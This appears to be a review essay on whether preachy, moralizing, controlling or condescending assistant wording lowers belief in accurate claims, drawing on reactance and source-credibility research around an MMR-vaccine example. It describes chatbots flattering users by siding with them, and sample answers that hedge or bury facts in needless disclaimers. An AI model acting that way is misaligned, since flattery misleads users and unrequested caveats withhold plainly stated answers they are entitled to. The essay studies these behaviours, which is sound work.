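# Does a preachy assistant tone make users reject accurate information?

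## What a preachy answer is and what it means to reject a claim

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions they might otherwise take to a doctor or a search engine. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used such a tool for health information or advice in the past year. Some correct answers are unwelcome, such as that a vaccine is safe or that a favourite theory is false. An assistant can give such an answer flatly or add a lecture. Developers have written rules against lecturing, and critics argue that it irritates people and that those who feel preached at stop believing the accompanying facts. Researchers have studied versions of this claim in health campaigns, in corrections on social media and, more recently, in conversations with chatbots.

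### One question, six answers

Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. The fear comes largely from a 1998 report on 12 children, which the journal later retracted. Researchers at UW Medicine have since checked the health records of more than 2.5 million American children and found no association between having the vaccine before age two and a later autism diagnosis (Dolan, 2026, *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link between MMR vaccine and autism*). A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies in 2025 and again found no causal link between vaccines and autism (UN News, 2025, *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*). So the accurate answer is no, and an assistant could give it in any of these ways.

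| Manner | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | No. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers who checked the records of more than 2.5 million children found no link. |
| Moralizing | No. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers who checked the records of more than 2.5 million children found no link. Vaccinating is the right thing to do, and parents who refuse are putting their own fears ahead of other people's babies. |
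| Controlling | No. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers who checked the records of more than 2.5 million children found no link. You must stop listening to this rumour and you must book the appointment. There is no excuse for waiting. |
| Condescending | No, and a little reading would have told you so. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers who checked the records of more than 2.5 million children found no link. Statistics can be hard to follow, so leave this one to the experts. |
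| Hedged | Probably not. It seems that the MMR vaccine may not cause autism. Researchers who checked the records of more than 2.5 million children appear to have found no link. |
| Buried in disclaimers | I am an AI and can make mistakes. This is general information and not medical advice. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Researchers who checked the records of more than 2.5 million children found no link. Every child is different. Please consult a qualified professional before making any health decision. |

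Preachy tone is wording that judges readers, or tells them what they ought to do, beyond what answering them requires. It covers moralizing, controlling and condescending answers. A parent who asks "should my daughter have the vaccine?" wants a recommendation, so "yes, she should" is not preachy, whereas the parent in the example asked about a cause.

Moralizing presents a belief or choice as a matter of right and wrong, and so implies a judgment of the person. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* gives the example of smoking, which some people see as a moral question and others as a personal preference. The objection to a moralizing answer is that it passes a judgment nobody asked for, but what it says can still be true. For example, refusing the MMR vaccine does raise the risk of measles for babies too young to have it, as UC Davis MIND Institute's *The Measles,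 Mumps and Rubella (MMR) vaccine does not cause autism* (2026) explains.

Controlling language consists of commands and denials of choice, such as "you must" or "there is no excuse", but researchers don't all define it the same way. *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* describes controlling communication as a style that uses shame and blame, which includes much moralizing. An experiment on "controlling" messages may therefore have tested commands and reproaches together, so it helps to check the exact wording before drawing a conclusion about either.

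Condescension is wording that implies the reader is ignorant or less capable than the speaker. It need not be rude. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) uses a definition in which such language reveals "a superior attitude towards others", often without the speaker noticing. In *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) write that condescension is often impossible to detect from a single sentence because it depends on the conversation and the social setting. For example, "Statistics can be hard to follow" might comfort one reader but insult another who teaches statistics.

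Hedges and disclaimers don't judge anybody, so they aren't part of a preachy tone, though they might also weaken a correct claim. A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the stated strength of a claim. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) lists the usual ones: "might", "may", "could", "possibly", "perhaps", "seems" and "appears". A disclaimer is a standard caution that an assistant adds whether or not the question calls for it.

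### Manner and content

Five of the six answers contain the same two factual sentences, word for word. The hedged answer cites the same research and favors the same conclusion, but it weakens the claim itself. "May not cause" is a weaker claim than "does not cause", so a reader who comes away less sure has understood the sentence correctly. The weaker wording is a fault if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that how confident it sounds doesn't match how likely the claim is to be true. The evidence that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism is strong, and the hedged answer understates it.

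A hedge can also change the message itself. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its web page on vaccines and autism. The new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, states that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", though it also states further down that reviews of the MMR vaccine found no association, with a high strength of evidence. FactCheck.org called the revised page misleading in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. A friendlier tone would not fix the page, because the problem is what it claims.

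An answer's manner can be separated from its content in practice. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the comments said that the person was in the wrong. The researchers had a language model rewrite each comment to show more conversational receptiveness, which is language that shows the writer has considered another person's view but is still free to disagree with it. The rewrites sounded much more receptive and kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases.

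### Four ways to reject an answer

The parent who "rejects" the assistant's answer might go on believing that the vaccine causes autism, decline the vaccination, think badly of the assistant, or take the next question elsewhere. Researchers measure these responses separately. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) asked people about belief (how far they agreed that "some vaccines cause autism in healthy children") and about following advice (how likely they would be to give a future child the MMR vaccine). Acceptance means that a person's belief moves towards an accurate claim, so only the first question is relevant to it.

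People's opinion of a speaker is largely a matter of source credibility, meaning how expert, trustworthy and well-meaning the speaker seems. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) divides trust in a chatbot into confidence in its capability and belief in its integrity, and treats the intention to use the chatbot again as a separate outcome.

The four do not always occur together. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These participants trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again, but they ended up about as convinced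 that they were in the right as participants who saw no banner. The experiment tested warning labels rather than a preachy tone, but it does show that people can trust an AI less and still be influenced by it.

The same thing can happen with an accurate claim. Suppose the parent gets the condescending answer, closes the app in annoyance and tells her husband that the assistant is insufferable. She also tells him that somebody checked 2.5 million children and found nothing. She thinks less of the assistant and may not ask it anything again, but her belief is now closer to the truth. Whether she books the appointment is a separate question.

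Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, found this pattern with outright insults. They showed 610 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which someone posted that pasteurizing milk destroys its nutrients. In some versions, two other users corrected the claim with the same facts but in a neutral, sympathetic or insulting tone ("don't be stupid", "idiots like you"). Participants rated the insulting corrections as less civil, but all three kinds reduced belief in the myth by about the same amount. However, the participants were watching a stranger be corrected on a topic few people care much about, so the result may not apply to a parent whom an assistant addresses directly about her own child.

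### Weaker corrections and backfire

If a preachy answer leaves people's beliefs less accurate than a plain answer would, it may be either a weaker correction or a backfire. Ecker and colleagues scored agreement with the autism statement from 0 to 5. Suppose a group of parents starts at 3, and a plain answer would bring them down to 1 but a condescending one only to 2. The condescending answer is a weaker correction because it halves the benefit, but it still leaves the parents better informed than before. Backfire means that belief ends up further from the truth than it would have with no message, so the parents would have to finish above 3, or above a similar group who got no answer.

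Researchers who compare only a rude message with a polite one cannot detect backfire, because neither group shows what people would have believed with no message. Belief also often drifts back towards its starting point in the days or weeks after a correction. This is not backfire, though Ecker and colleagues note that some reports of backfire show nothing more. They repeated a well-known study in which a sheet of vaccine myths and facts had seemed to strengthen the myths, and found no backfire from any of the formats they tried. Their experiment had 380 participants in the UK and a control group, with measurements taken beforehand and a week afterwards.

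### The argument in four premises

The case against preachy answers, taken as a claim about belief and not just about manners, needs four things to be true.

1. Preachy wording makes readers feel ordered about or judged.
2. That feeling produces resistance or distrust.
3. Resistance or distrust lowers belief in the claim itself.
4. The same happens when the speaker is an AI.

The resistance in premise 2 is what psychologists call reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that feels threatened. Richards, Curcio and Hall (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, tested something close to the first three premises. In April 2021, 190 people in the US who had not completed a COVID-19 vaccination each read a post attributed to the CDC. The post included either "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible" or "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" The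 second wording made people feel that the message threatened their freedom. People who felt more threatened reported more anger and more negative thoughts, and those with more of both had a worse attitude to the vaccine.

That supports premises 1 and 2, at least for commands. It doesn't support premise 3, because the attitude questions measured whether people thought vaccines were good or bad, wise or foolish. Someone can resent a vaccine while knowing that it does not cause autism. The argument depends most on premise 3, and the milk experiment counts against it, though only for onlookers. Premise 4 may or may not hold. A program has no authority over anyone, so people might resent its orders less than an official's, or they might find them more presumptuous.

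### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to read different wordings. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance is an effect of the wording.

Researchers compare effects across studies with different scales using the standardized difference *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the experiment by Richards and colleagues, perceived threat averaged 3.97 out of 7 after "You MUST" and 3.09 after "Please choose", with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so *d* is roughly 0.6. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning banners lowered trust by between 0.11 and 0.18. Zhou and colleagues found that detailed explanations of AI's risks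 lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 compared with a standard disclaimer. At that size, about two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trust AI more than the average reader of the explanations does.

A correlation, *r*, describes how closely two measurements go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Isley and colleagues built an automatic score for how receptive a text sounds. It correlated with human ratings at 0.48, so the two tended to rise together, with many exceptions. A correlation alone cannot show whether one thing causes the other or a third causes both.

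Mediation is an effect that works through an intermediate step, as the argument's first three premises require. For example, in *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk messages*, Rohde, Payne and colleagues (2026) assigned 799 US adults to read either that alcohol causes cancer (or raises the risk of it) or the same statement softened with "may". The firmer wording raised reactance by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, and each extra point of reactance was associated with 0.40 points less certainty about the link. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.11. The direct effect, which includes everything that did not pass through reactance, was +0.54. The total effect was therefore a gain of about 0.43 points, so the firmer wording made people more certain of the link even though it also raised reactance.

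Mediation results call for more caution than the main results of the same experiments. The researchers randomly assigned the messages people read but not how annoyed they felt, so people who were already sceptical may have been both more annoyed and less convinced. One of the three statements that Rohde and colleagues used to measure reactance was "The health effect in this message is overblown". Someone who simply disbelieves the message would agree with that, so part of the apparent effect of reactance on disbelief may be disbelief measured twice.

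## Reactance: how people respond to being told what to do

The idea that readers resist orders comes mostly from reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. Health communication researchers have used it to explain why some campaigns fail.

### Brehm's four steps

Reactance begins with a freedom, by which Brehm meant a belief about how one may act. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, explains that people have a freedom only if they know of it and think they can use it. A parent who has never thought of the MMR vaccine as optional doesn't feel free to refuse it, so telling her "you must book the appointment" takes no freedom away from her.

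The next element is a threat, which is anything that makes the freedom harder to use. *A case for directives* (Staunton, Alvaro and Rosenberg, 2020) distinguishes threatening a freedom from eliminating it. A life sentence eliminates the freedom to travel, whereas a city rule that limits alcohol sales to three days a week only threatens the freedom to drink. Messages generally threaten a freedom rather than eliminate it, because the reader can still ignore them.

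The threat then arouses reactance. People react more strongly when the freedom matters to them, and more strongly to someone with power over them, such as an employer, than to a peer. Some people are also more prone to reactance than others. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory raised reactance only among people who scored high on this trait. Reactance also depends on state of mind. In another experiment the paper describes, a controlling message provoked more reactance than a supportive one among people who felt safe and certain, but not among those who felt uncertain.

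Finally, people try to restore the freedom. The direct way is to do what the message forbids or refuse what it recommends, which researchers call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Indirect ways include watching friends do the forbidden thing, coming to like it more, or disparaging whoever issued the order.

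Only some of these responses involve disbelief. A parent who decides that the assistant is a bully may feel back in control without changing her mind about autism. But Reynolds-Tylus also describes someone who rejects a factual claim, responding to a message against binge drinking by denying that binge drinking is a serious problem. So under the theory, reactance can lower belief in an accurate claim but doesn't have to.

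### Measuring reactance

For almost 40 years, researchers had no accepted way to measure reactance. Brehm thought nobody could measure it directly, so researchers inferred it from its supposed results, such as a boomerang effect. Reynolds-Tylus points out that this made it too easy to blame reactance whenever a message failed.

In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested whether reactance is anger alone, counterarguing alone, both with separate effects on persuasion, or both so intertwined that their effects can't be separated. They ran two experiments, one about flossing and one about student drinking, in which people read either a forceful or a mild message. The intertwined account fit the data best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. A 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 20 earlier studies with 4,942 participants,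 supported the same account.

Dillard and Shen measured anger by asking people to rate, from 0 to 4, how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message had made them feel. To measure negative thoughts, they had participants write down whatever they had thought while reading. Research assistants then set aside feelings and irrelevant remarks and counted the critical thoughts. Many later researchers have instead asked people to rate their own thoughts, which is quicker.

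A message can annoy people without threatening their freedom, for example through bad grammar or an ugly font, so researchers usually measure perceived threat separately. They use items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me".

The theory also requires the sense of threat to come before the anger and negative thoughts. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested this order against its logical alternatives in an online experiment with 955 people and found more support for it than for the alternatives. The participants were prospective advisers responding to someone's request for help. They felt more threatened by an indirect request when they thought the other person could have controlled the problem, and those who felt more reactance gave worse advice. The experiment didn't test whether people who *receive* unwelcome advice stop believing what it contains.

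### Forceful and mild wordings

Most experiments compare a forceful message with a mild one. The table gives some of the wordings researchers have used. The drugs example comes from Rosenberg and colleagues, and the others come from Staunton and colleagues.

| Topic | Forceful | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Flossing | "Do it because you have to. Floss every single day." | "In fact, you may want to try it today." |
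| Exercise | "you really must exercise" | "you may want to consider more physical activity" |
| Organ donation | "Stop the denial!" | "a highly personal decision" |
| Alcohol | "Any reasonable person must acknowledge these conclusions" | "We believe that these conclusions are reasonable" |
| Drugs | "Only complete idiots would do drugs" | "It's your health, your body, your brain" |

The forceful messages are forceful in different ways. The flossing message is a plain command, the alcohol message condescends by implying that anyone who disagrees is unreasonable, and the drugs message is an insult. The forceful alcohol message also sounds more certain than the mild one, with evidence described as "conclusive" rather than "good". If people react badly to a message like that, it's hard to tell whether they mind the order, the condescension or the certainty.

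Kalny and Walter (2024), in *Tipping the Scales of Psychological Reactance*, tested the effects of commands and certainty separately in two online experiments, on climate change and genetically modified organisms. In the first, with 274 people, commands increased anger and perceived threat, but wording that left no room for doubt did not. In the second, with 402 people, uncertain wording lowered both. This suggests that people can take a confident statement of fact more calmly than an order, which matters when an assistant has to correct someone. However, the evidence comes from only two experiments, and anger and perceived threat are not the same as disbelief.

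### How much difference the wording makes

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Compared with mild wording, threatening wording raised anger (*r* = .21) and negative thoughts (*r* = .17). Both effects are between small and medium (*d* of roughly 0.4 and 0.35). People who were angrier or had more negative thoughts were less persuaded (*r* = −.23 and −.18, respectively).

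Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful wording costs by making people react:

- through anger, .21 × −.23 ≈ −.05
- through negative thoughts, .17 × −.18 ≈ −.03

Anger and negative thoughts overlap, so adding the two figures would count much of the same reaction twice. The larger figure, −.05, corresponds to a *d* of about −0.1. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, that is 0.14 of a point. About 54% of people who read the mild message would be more persuaded than the average reader of the forceful one; 50% would mean no difference.

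The other recent meta-analysis, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), covers 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Its results were also broadly in line with the theory but varied a great deal from study to study, and the type of sample and the participants' age and gender explained some of the variation. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistently negative but fairly weak. Ma and colleagues also catalogued the threatening features in each message, such as "must", exclamation marks and explicit denials of choice. The number of such features did not predict how strongly people reacted, so deleting one "must" out of three may not help much. The two meta-analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise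 be.

Li and Shi found that people reacted more strongly to text than to richer formats such as video, and more strongly when the message concerned a habit, according to *Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University press release about their work. An assistant's written answer is text, but believing that a vaccine causes autism isn't a habit, so it's unclear whether these findings imply a stronger or weaker reaction from the parent. Stressing the benefits of acting rather than the harms of not acting made almost no difference to reactance.

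The press release also claims that forceful language drives people to do the opposite of what a message asks. Li and Shi's pooled comparisons can't show that, because they compare forceful wording with mild wording rather than with no message. In this research, "persuasion" mostly means attitudes and intentions, such as whether people think flossing is a good idea and plan to do it. Forceful language might affect belief in a factual claim less, or differently.

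Most of these experiments also use a single message, whereas a conversation with an assistant can contain many. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two opposite effects that an earlier message could have. One is a "reactive spiral", in which one threat makes people more sensitive to the next. The other is a decoy effect, in which people vent their irritation on the earlier message and then react less to the one that follows. If the spiral account is right, an assistant that lectures early in a conversation might make users resist even a polite correction later.

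### Why the multiplied figure is only a rough guide

The estimate of −.05 could overstate or understate the effect. One problem is that the link between anger and persuasion is only a correlation. If the angriest readers were mostly sceptical already, a polite message might not have persuaded them either, and the estimate would overstate the harm done by the wording.

The calculation also leaves out the other effects of forceful wording. Staunton and colleagues argue that direct messages are easier to understand, while words such as "perhaps" can leave readers unsure what the writer recommends. A message can therefore annoy people and still persuade them, as in the alcohol experiment where firmer wording raised both reactance and certainty about the cancer risk.

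In autumn 2020, Krpan and Dolan (2021), in *You Must Stay at Home!*, showed 1,969 people in the UK six pieces of COVID-19 advice, such as washing hands often, and asked each person to pick one they could follow better. For comparison, one group read nothing more. A second read a polite request to try to follow the advice, which said they weren't obliged to. The third read that they absolutely must follow it under every circumstance.

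| Message | Sense of threat (1–7) | Anger at the message (1–7) | Intention to follow the advice (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.85 | 2.45 | 5.16 |
| Polite request | 2.91 | 2.34 | 6.38 |
| Command | 4.51 | 3.51 | 5.74 |

The command made people feel much more threatened and angry. It worked less well than the polite request but better than no request. An experiment that compared only the two messages would have shown a drop from 6.38 for the polite request to 5.74 for the command, which might easily have been mistaken for a backfire. In an earlier study of 1,719 people, Krpan and Dolan also found that commands worked better than no request, both for COVID-19 advice and for general health advice such as sleeping enough.

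In Krpan and Dolan's mediation analysis, the command raised intentions by 0.58 points compared with no request. It lowered them by an estimated 0.51 points through the sense of threat and 0.38 through anger, but the rest of its effect raised them by about 1.50. The indirect effects through threat and anger can therefore mislead when read alone, because they add up to a drop of about 0.9 points. Krpan and Dolan attribute the rise to the command telling people to do something, which they say outweighed irritation at how it was put.

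The comparison between the polite request and the command is flawed, however, because people who read the request also had to indicate whether they intended to follow the advice, while those who read the command only confirmed that they had read and understood it. Stating an intention may have strengthened it, so the wording might not account for the whole 0.64-point gap. The differences also didn't clearly carry over into behavior. When Krpan and Dolan contacted people again three days later, they found no clear difference in how often the groups reported following the advice, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

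### Can a bare fact threaten a freedom?

Nearly all of this research is about telling people what to do. When a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, the answer "No, it does not" states a fact rather than giving an order. It might still provoke reactance, because Brehm counted opinions as well as actions as freedoms, and Rosenberg and colleagues describe reactance as a response to threats to "freedom of behavior or belief". Wordings such as "it is impossible to deny" clearly threaten the freedom to hold an opinion, but it's less obvious that a plain statement of the evidence does.

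A fact can also imply an instruction. If the parent has put off the appointment because of the autism rumor, "the vaccine does not cause autism" removes her reason for waiting. She may hear "so go and book the appointment", and could feel some of the same pressure as she would from a command.

Researchers disagree about whether messages about the scientific consensus on climate change cause reactance. These messages report that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, without asking anyone to do anything. A 2019 experiment found no increase in reactance overall, but found one among people who questioned climate change, especially Republicans. *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019) reports a failed attempt to repeat that result with 6,301 American adults. Another paper in the same journal has the opposite conclusion as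 its title, *Climate Change Consensus Messages Cause Reactance* (2023).

In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) conclude that conservatives may react against messages about the scientific consensus on climate change, but that there is no meta-analytic evidence that these messages backfire.

The best evidence on the other side is Zhao and Fink's *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages* (2020). In their experiment with 458 people, messages that agreed with readers' views persuaded them, but messages that went against their views pushed their beliefs in the opposite direction. Reactance statistically accounted for this. The result matters here because Zhao and Fink measured belief, and because people reacted to how far the message was from their own view, not to how bossy it was. But it is a single experiment, and the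 reactance explanation has the same weakness as other mediation results. The result also fits poorly with that of Rode and colleagues, who found no evidence that messages reporting what experts think backfire.

A gentler tone can't remove all of the reactance if the fact itself provokes it. A parent who is sure that a vaccine harmed her child may be angry at any answer that amounts to "no", even a plain one. An assistant can answer without telling her what to do, but it would have to change the fact to make it welcome.

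### Reminders that the choice is the reader's

A common remedy for reactance is to remind people that they are free to decide. In a 2007 experiment, Claude Miller and colleagues had college students read a message about exercise that ended with either an unrelated sentence or a reminder that included the words "The choice is yours. You're free to decide for yourself." Students who read the reminder felt less threatened than those who didn't. Researchers call this kind of reminder a restoration postscript because it's meant to give back the freedom the message seemed to take away.

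The reminder can also come before the message. Richards, Bessarabova and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Psychological Reactance to Health Promotion Messages*, gave 394 people forceful or mild messages about exercise or nutrition, with a reminder before the message, after it, or not at all. Both placements were equally effective at reducing the reactance that more threatening messages provoked. The reminders also indirectly affected people's intentions through their attitudes, and this effect was still present a week later. The indirect effect was calculated by multiplying path estimates, so it's less secure than the effect on reactance.

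Adding a reminder as a postscript doesn't always work. In a study of recycling messages, a postscript made a forceful message seem less threatening but had no such effect on a mild one. Postscripts on radio advertisements for organ donation also had no effect, though they were under 10 words long, compared with more than 50 in the successful studies. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that adding a postscript to a mild message can backfire. Staunton and colleagues question the need for postscripts, since they repair damage the writer could have avoided. An assistant that doesn't write "you must" would have little need for one.

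Giving people an actual choice may work better than telling them they have one. *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (Shen, 2015) reports an experiment with 814 people in which messages about skin cancer provoked less reactance when they offered two options, such as wearing protective clothing or using sunscreen, instead of one. The difference was greatest when the wording was forceful. Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues later found that people given advice on saving energy and water felt less threatened when they could choose from five suggestions than when they had to follow all five.

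These reminders all concern actions, and they don't transfer easily to facts. The parent can decide whether to book an appointment, but not whether the vaccine causes autism. "You're free to decide for yourself" is true of the appointment but misleading about autism, because it might suggest that the evidence is evenly balanced. Rosenberg and colleagues propose ending a vaccination message with "Ultimately, the decision to vaccinate your child is yours", which is accurate wherever the law leaves it to parents, and then adding that the parent knows what is best for her child's health. That addition might calm her, but if she still believes the autism rumor, it also affirms that belief.

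## Moral judgment, condescension and the credibility of the speaker

Preachy wording could also lower belief in people who don't feel ordered about. A parent who hears contempt in an answer may decide that the speaker is hostile, biased or self-important, and then give less weight to everything in it, including the 2.5 million health records. The cause would be reduced source credibility rather than reactance. Readers who feel that their freedom is threatened can restore it by ignoring the advice, whereas losing trust in the speaker gives them a reason to doubt the facts.

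### The parts of source credibility

Van Meurs, Oude Groeniger and colleagues (2022), in *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, measured the three parts of source credibility (expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill) by asking whether the people behind a message "are experts", "are honest" and "want what is best for me". Other researchers call trustworthiness "integrity" and goodwill "benevolence".

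A sensible reader would use these judgments to decide how much an answer should change her mind. Suppose the parent thinks there is a 50% chance that the MMR vaccine causes autism. She believes an assistant would say "no" 90% of the time if the vaccine didn't cause autism and 10% of the time if it did. A "no" is then nine times as likely if there is no link, so it should raise her confidence that there is none from 50% to 90%. Now suppose the tone convinces her that the assistant is promoting a cause and would say "no" 45% of the time even if the vaccine did cause autism. A "no" is then only twice as likely if there is no link, so it should raise her confidence only to 67%.

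The correction is weaker, but it has not backfired. She would end up below 50% only if she thought the assistant was more likely to say "no" when the true answer was yes than when it was no.

Ignorance and dishonesty bring the ratio closer to one, but ill will does so only if it gives the speaker a reason to mislead. An insufferable doctor who knows the research and reports it honestly is as good a guide to the vaccine as a charming one. The speaker's character also matters less when the answer cites something the reader can check.

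Moralizing should damage trustworthiness as well as goodwill, because people with a cause may slant the facts to serve it. Condescension should mostly damage goodwill, though it could also make the speaker seem less expert if they have misjudged the reader, as when an assistant explains percentages to a statistics teacher. Commands should also damage goodwill, because they suggest that the speaker cares more about compliance than about the person. These are predictions, since experimenters have tended to mix moralizing, condescension and commands with each other or with plain rudeness.

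### People who expect a sermon

Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for the first three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative the student's words were (*r* = −.52). On a seven-point scale, the students rated vegetarians as only 0.32 points more moral than other people, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points.

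In a second study, 255 meat-eating students rated vegetarians either before or after answering questions about how vegetarians would judge their morals. Those who answered the questions first rated vegetarians less favorably (*d* ≈ 0.3), even though no vegetarian had said anything to them. The students also seem to have overestimated how harshly vegetarians would judge them. In a follow-up survey, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate them −1.14 on a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3, but vegetarians' actual ratings averaged −0.33.

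A user might find an answer preachy even when it isn't, especially on a subject where other people have already criticized them. Reactions seem to depend on whether the listener has something to feel accused of. In *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?*, participants disparaged someone who gave moral reasons for a sustainable choice more than someone who gave self-interested ones, but only when the participants' own choices were at issue. People with nothing at stake rated the moral speaker more favorably. By analogy, a moralizing answer about vaccines might irritate a parent who has put off the appointment but not a student writing an essay.

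The kind of moral reason a speaker gives may matter too. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who cited duty than from one who cited consequences, and thought less of the vegan who cited duty. "Parents have a duty to vaccinate" might therefore irritate users more than "measles can kill babies too young for the vaccine".

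*Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* points out that people may take moral criticism from an outsider as an attempt to look superior. The paper tests whether it helps if the critic makes clear that they mean well.

### Aggressive and arrogant scientists

König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, compared scientists who used aggressive or neutral language in a debate, such as "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes" instead of "a series of methodological mistakes". People rated the aggressive scientist as less competent, sincere, benevolent and likable, and the information as less credible. This is some of the clearest evidence that a hostile tone can make a claim less credible, as well as the speaker. But "really dumb" also makes the criticism harsher, so some viewers may have doubted it because it was a stronger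 claim.

In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021) gave 222 trainee teachers a newspaper article in which two scientists argued for and against a fictional vocabulary program. Both versions of the article contained the same arguments, but a scientist "replied" in one and "retorted aggressively" in the other. The aggressive version lowered ratings of the scientists' benevolence (*d* = 0.76) and integrity (*d* = 0.65) much more than ratings of their expertise (*d* = 0.27).

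Arrogance has a similar pattern. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, studied intellectual humility, the awareness that one's own knowledge may be limited or wrong. In one experiment, 317 people read about a researcher working on treatments for long COVID. A colleague described her as either "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something" or "not afraid to assert what she knows", and a neutral version left out such cues. Trust averaged 6.43 out of 7 for the humble researcher, 6.17 for the neutral one and 5.62 for the arrogant one. In this and two similar experiments, the description explained 19–26% of the variation in benevolence ratings and 6–14% of the variation in expertise ratings.

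The neutral researcher scored much closer to the humble one than to the arrogant one. Koetke and colleagues suggest that people assume scientists are fairly humble and dislike it when they aren't. *Does being a jerk work?* (2018) also gives violated expectations as one explanation for the effect of aggression in science blogs. If so, the damage a tone does depends partly on what people expect of the speaker, and users who expect an assistant to be polite might find condescension from it especially jarring.

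Adding warmth to correct a preachy tone can also reduce trust. In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, readers of an online health forum found an author who used positive language more manipulative, less sincere and less benevolent than one who wrote neutrally, and found that author's health claims less credible.

### From disliking the speaker to doubting the claim

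A few experiments measured both what people thought of the speaker and whether they accepted the message. The table gives the size of each change as *d*, where a negative value means a less favorable opinion or less acceptance. Most figures come from converting published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | Comparison | Opinion of the speaker | Acceptance of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
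| Tkotz and colleagues | aggressive vs. neutral scientists | −0.76 (benevolence) | −0.04 |
| Koetke and colleagues, research on political conversations | arrogant vs. neutral scientist | −0.66 (trust) | −0.18 |
| Koetke and colleagues, research on plant-rich diets | arrogant vs. humble scientist | −0.94 (trust) | −0.31 |
| Hachaturyan and colleagues, sugar video | child vs. physician as narrator | −0.59 (expertise) | +0.06 |

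In each case, opinion of the speaker fell at least three times as far as acceptance of the message. Two of the changes in acceptance were close to zero, and the −0.18 was too small to distinguish from chance. The dislike seems to have mainly affected how people judged the speaker, rather than whether they accepted the message.

However, the result from Tkotz and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. The two scientists were on opposite sides and both lost their tempers. A reader who discounted both equally would have formed the same opinion of the program as one who discounted neither, so the experiment could hardly have detected discounting.

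The experiments by Koetke and colleagues don't have this problem, and in the one on long COVID, people believed the arrogant researcher's findings less than the neutral one's. But a scientist who can't admit a mistake is probably more likely to publish one, so people may have doubted her findings because they inferred that her work was less reliable, rather than to punish her for her manner. That inference is harder to apply to a condescending assistant that reports other people's research.

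Readers can also believe a claim less without losing trust in the speaker. In another of their studies, 679 people read an interview with a scientist about taking a break from social media. When the scientist described the limits of the results, readers believed the research less than readers of a neutral interview did (4.89 against 5.39), but they trusted the scientist no less. Personal humility, such as admitting to a wrong prediction, did not reduce belief in the research.

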